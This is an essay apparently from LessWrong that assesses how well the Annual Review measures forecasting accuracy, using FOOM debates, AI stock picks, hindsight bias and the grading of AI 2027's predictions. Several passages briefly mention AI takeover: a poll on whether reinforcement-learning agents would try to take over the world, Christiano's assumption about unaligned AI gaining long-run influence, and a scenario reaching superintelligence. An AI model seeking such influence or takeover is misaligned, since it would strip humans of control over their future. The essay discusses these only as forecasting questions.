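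A LessWrong user read about 700 pages of the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson for *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023). FOOM itself hadn't been tested, so the post compares the two on side issues where strong evidence had since come in. It concludes that Hanson "probably does a little better", though other weightings could produce a tie or a clear win for Hanson.

The strongest point against Yudkowsky was that he had been dismissive of running old methods with more computing power, which is roughly how modern AI took off. Some commenters thought he deserved more credit. One argued that people in 2008 would have made rapid progress if they had been given today's research papers, even without today's chips.

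Other points are open to dispute. Hanson expected AI systems to exchange what they have learned, and the post credits him because developers can sometimes merge two neural networks by averaging their internal numbers. Commenters replied that this usually works only for networks that share a starting point and some early training, and that companies mostly train new systems from scratch, as Yudkowsky would have expected. Another commenter objected that Hanson had admired Cyc, a project to write human knowledge into a computer by hand, a method very different from how language models learn.

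A participant in the 2023 Review concluded from these disputes that if people still argue about whether a prediction came true after its date has passed, it may have been astrology. By astrology the reviewer meant writing things that readers will later take for correct predictions, as opposed to predicting the future and writing it down. The reviewer admitted to having the same problem. The post itself advises readers to ignore anyone who boasts of a great track record without pointing to specific predictions. Yudkowsky has claimed that he came off better than Hanson, and some readers of their debate agree, but the dispute over the scoring makes that claim hard to assess.

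The warning also applies to parts of "What 2026 looks like", such as the line "The hype is building", which is closer to a horoscope than to a forecast in the reviewer's sense. The post's compute figure is a forecast in that sense.

### Stock picks

Forecasts about share prices are much less open to dispute. In the 2023 Review, people calculated what a buyer would have earned from stocks picked in posts about investing in AI. One set, containing TSMC, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, ASML and Nvidia, returned 60% a year when weighted by the companies' market value. That was far more than the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, which returned about 26% in 2023 and 25% in 2024, including dividends.

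A longer list of stocks from another post returned about 36% in 2024, excluding six that the reviewer's tool couldn't find. That was about 11 percentage points more than the index returned, though the reviewer called the two "roughly on par".

One good year is weak evidence of skill, especially when the stocks tend to rise and fall together. If the gap between a basket like this and the index has a standard deviation of 15 points, luck alone would produce a lead of 11 points or more in roughly one year out of four. The six missing stocks could also have changed the result.

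Good returns are also weak evidence about timelines. Nvidia's shares can rise sharply because companies are buying more chips, whether AGI is four years away or forty. Erdil had said in the dialogue that it is hard to tell what share prices would look like if investors did expect AGI soon.

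## How reliable is the review as a test of accuracy?

Voters in the 2023 Review ranked "AI Timelines" highly, although its three participants gave median dates up to 36 years apart for the same milestone. At most one of them can turn out to be close, so voters must have valued something other than a correct forecast, probably the chance to see exactly where three well-informed people disagree.

A post's rank is therefore weak evidence of whether its forecast was right. The best defence of the review is that it also produces written assessments. Readers can learn far more about what was wrong with Kokotajlo's post on soft takeoff from his self-review than from the post's rank. Anyone who wants to know whether a post was accurate should read the reviews and mostly ignore the rank.

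### The forecasts nobody brings back

That advice doesn't help with the many posts that have no reviews. Suppose LessWrong users make 100 bold forecasts and 10 come true. If readers nominate all 10 successes and only 10 of the 90 failures, half of the forecasts under review will be correct, although the real success rate was one in ten. The bias could also run the other way if reviewers prefer to criticize famous failures. Either way, the success rate among reviewed posts is a poor guide to how well LessWrong users forecast.

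The organisers set out to find the best posts, and for that purpose it hardly matters if bad ones disappear. A better way to measure forecasting skill is to ask many people the same questions in advance and score every answer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of this kind, in which people chose whether to take part but could not later remove answers that turned out wrong. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

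Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the predictions of different groups of forecasters with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. The Annual Review can't produce a comparison like this because the authors it covers made different claims about different things.

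### Knowing how it turned out

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. He gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. On average, those who didn't know the result gave a British victory a chance of about 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. He told other groups that the war had ended differently, and they also gave the ending they had been told a higher chance. In another experiment he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but knowing it still raised their estimates.

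Knowing the outcome can bias a reviewer in either direction. A forecast that came true may seem obvious, so the author gets too little credit. But the reviewer may also read a vague sentence as a precise hit, especially if the author is a friend. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author wrote that someone who didn't notice the date on Kokotajlo's "What 2026 looks like" might take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". The co-author may well be right, but already knew the history and was working with Kokotajlo.

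In the first Review, the organisers hid authors' names and randomised the order of the results. A few years later, they had mostly stopped doing this to help people sort through the posts efficiently. They reasoned that readers can tell who wrote a post once they start reading.

Dates and numbers offer better protection against hindsight bias, because hindsight can't change what the author wrote down. Graders can also commit to a standard. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) is an outsider's assessment of a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027. The grader judged three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two open and two too early to grade, and listed the evidence that would reverse each verdict. The verdicts still came after two years of events, but the list leaves less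 room to change the standard later.

### One date for every forecast

A post gets its only scheduled review when it is one to two years old, however far ahead its predictions extend. Kokotajlo published "What 2026 looks like" in August 2021, and the 2021 Review opened on 1 December 2022. The story runs to 2026, but voters could then check only its predictions for 2022, which make up 9 of the 35 that a LessWrong user later graded. Those 9 turned out to be the most accurate, so voters saw the story's record at its best.

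A fixed date at least ensures that the check happens, and it prompted Kokotajlo to publish his overdue correction on soft takeoff. Users can also return to a post at any time, as the grader of the 35 predictions did in 2025, but that depends on someone volunteering, which is more likely for a famous post. Scheduling a second review for after the last date in an author's forecast would solve much of the problem.

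### Polls and appeals for criticism

The organisers have asked reviewers for more criticism several times. Raemon published an appeal titled *Please Critique Things for the Review!* in January 2020, three days after voting began in the first round, according to LessWrong's index of review posts. The organisers were still asking during the 2024 Review.

A year after Raemon's appeal, the user Bird Concept tried something closer to forecasting. *Credence polls for 26 claims from the 2019 Review* presented claims from ten posts or series, and readers rated how likely each one was to be true, from 1% to 99%. Bird Concept quoted some claims directly and reworded others to make them easier to disprove. Bird Concept wanted the answers to start discussions and to be visible to people when they voted.

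Eight of the 26 claims were about AI alignment. One was Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption". It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much. *Bird Concept's 2019 Reviews* asked whether this was close enough to true for people to act as if it were. The 23 answers ranged from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%, though some people may have answered after the vote.

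The other seven AI claims came from a series by the user TurnTrout on measuring and limiting an AI's impact. They were technical, and few people answered. Only three people estimated the probability that agents trained by powerful reinforcement learning on arbitrary rewards would generally try to take over the world. They answered 75%, 90% and 95%, and the 75% was TurnTrout's own.

Unlike a ranking, the polls showed that most respondents doubted a premise Christiano considered safe to rely on. But they couldn't show who was right, because none of the AI claims had a deadline. The only two claims with future dates concerned water bills in 2030 and housing by 2035, and both assumed that someone would first fill in part of San Francisco Bay. Readers could also see other people's answers by name unless they changed a setting, so early answers may have influenced later ones. Bird Concept had warned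 readers to treat the claims as polls rather than full forecasting questions.

In January 2023, during the 2021 Review, members of the LessWrong team asked users to review AI alignment posts "to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review", so they evidently didn't think they had one yet. LessWrong's index lists no separate alignment review in later rounds.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Grading each prediction in a scenario separately gives firmer results. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, describes a fictional company that automates its own coding, then its research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its stated goal was predictive accuracy.

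In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. It expressed the result of each measurable prediction as a pace, where 1 means that reality is on schedule and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that AI companies would reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months after publication. OpenAI took about six months, so on this measure reality moved at between a third and a half of the predicted pace.

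| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Seven of the 15 measurable predictions were about computing power. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median is 84%. The graders instead combined the results within each category before averaging the categories, which gave 58–66%, summarised as roughly 65%. They argued that computing power deserved less weight because most of their uncertainty about timelines concerns what a given amount of it will achieve. That reason is sensible, and their method gave them a harsher grade than weighting every prediction equally would have.

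They were less strict with the predictions without numbers and judged most of them to be on pace. One long passage described how companies train models to follow a written specification. They admitted that this was already true when they published, so it was an easy prediction.

One critic objected that the 65% figure mainly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world. The critic thought the most important measure was "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up AI research. On the group's own figures, uplift had moved at only 17% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo replied that it had grown about as fast as he expected, but from a lower starting point.

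An example with invented numbers shows how both could be right. Suppose the scenario had AI speeding up research by 20% in April 2025 and 50% at the end of the year, and the graders now think the true figures were 0% and 25%. The speedup grew by 25 points instead of the predicted 30, which is 83% of the predicted pace. But if the graders measure from the scenario's starting point of 20%, it grew by only 5 points, or 17% of the predicted pace. Reality is behind the scenario in this example, but the gap has widened only from 20 points to 25.

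The choice of baseline also mattered for coding. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length, in human working time, of the coding tasks that AI can complete with an 80% success rate. This length was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the forecasting group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group originally shared, which contained an error.

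*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check, was more favorable, finding that the predictions for August 2025 seemed to have come true in September, "late by weeks, not months". But August was only about four months after AI 2027 was published, so a one-month delay means the predictions took about 25% longer than expected to come true.

It is also unclear how much a pace of 65% should count against the forecasters. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. In a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027*, one of them described the scenario as roughly their 80th percentile for speed, so they expected reality to be slower.

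### A grade that kept changing

By April 2026 coding agents had improved faster than the group expected. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that events were moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

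Part of that rise may come from a change in what the forecasters counted. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had included the disappointing SWE-bench score, and the computing predictions for late 2025. The forecasters' biggest error was about public attention to AI, which hadn't risen in the survey they used. They wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. A commenter trusted the survey more than the forecasters' impressions, because the forecasters mostly hear from people who already care about AI. One of them agreed that, without other evidence, readers should trust the survey more too. The scenario's section on mid-2026 was also wrong about China, which had not merged its AI projects into one national effort.

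Then in November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that if METR is right, AI-driven acceleration is five months *ahead* of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this much acceleration by November below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. METR's estimate covers only one company, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so this grade may change again. Still, a reader who saw only the February grade would have a badly outdated picture by the end of the year.

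### What a written review can add

A score can't show whether a forecast came true for the reasons its author gave. In a critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, the blogger titotal objected to a curve on which each doubling of the length of task that AI can handle takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many doublings take 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months, so AI could handle tasks of any length within five years, whether it started from one minute or one day. This objection would stand even if the early part of the curve matched the data for 2025 perfectly.

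A reviewer who grades only a critic's conclusion can also miss a useful part of the criticism. In a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a LessWrong user quoted Scott Alexander's retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's older "bio anchors" model of AI timelines. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing power, but had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, those rates give a 3.7-fold and a 243-fold improvement. The blogger nostalgebraist had complained that this complicated model depended on one or two numbers, and that many of its inputs were rough guesses. nostalgebraist's main example, about Moore's law, was wrong, but a secondary example was algorithmic progress, which Cotra had underestimated.

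The review is a much weaker test of claims that nobody can measure. Another commenter pointed out that graders can rigorously score claims about benchmarks and revenue, but can't grade the claim that a model "was aligned" until something goes wrong. A reviewer can usefully explain why such a claim is vague or badly supported, but that doesn't establish whether it is true. A handful of reviews also can't show whether events an author gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, because that takes many forecasts with clear outcomes.

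*AI 2027* is eligible for the 2025 Review. If that round follows the usual schedule, voting will end around February 2027. Reviewers will be able to check the predictions for 2025 and 2026, but hardly any of those for 2027, when the scenario's takeoff happens.
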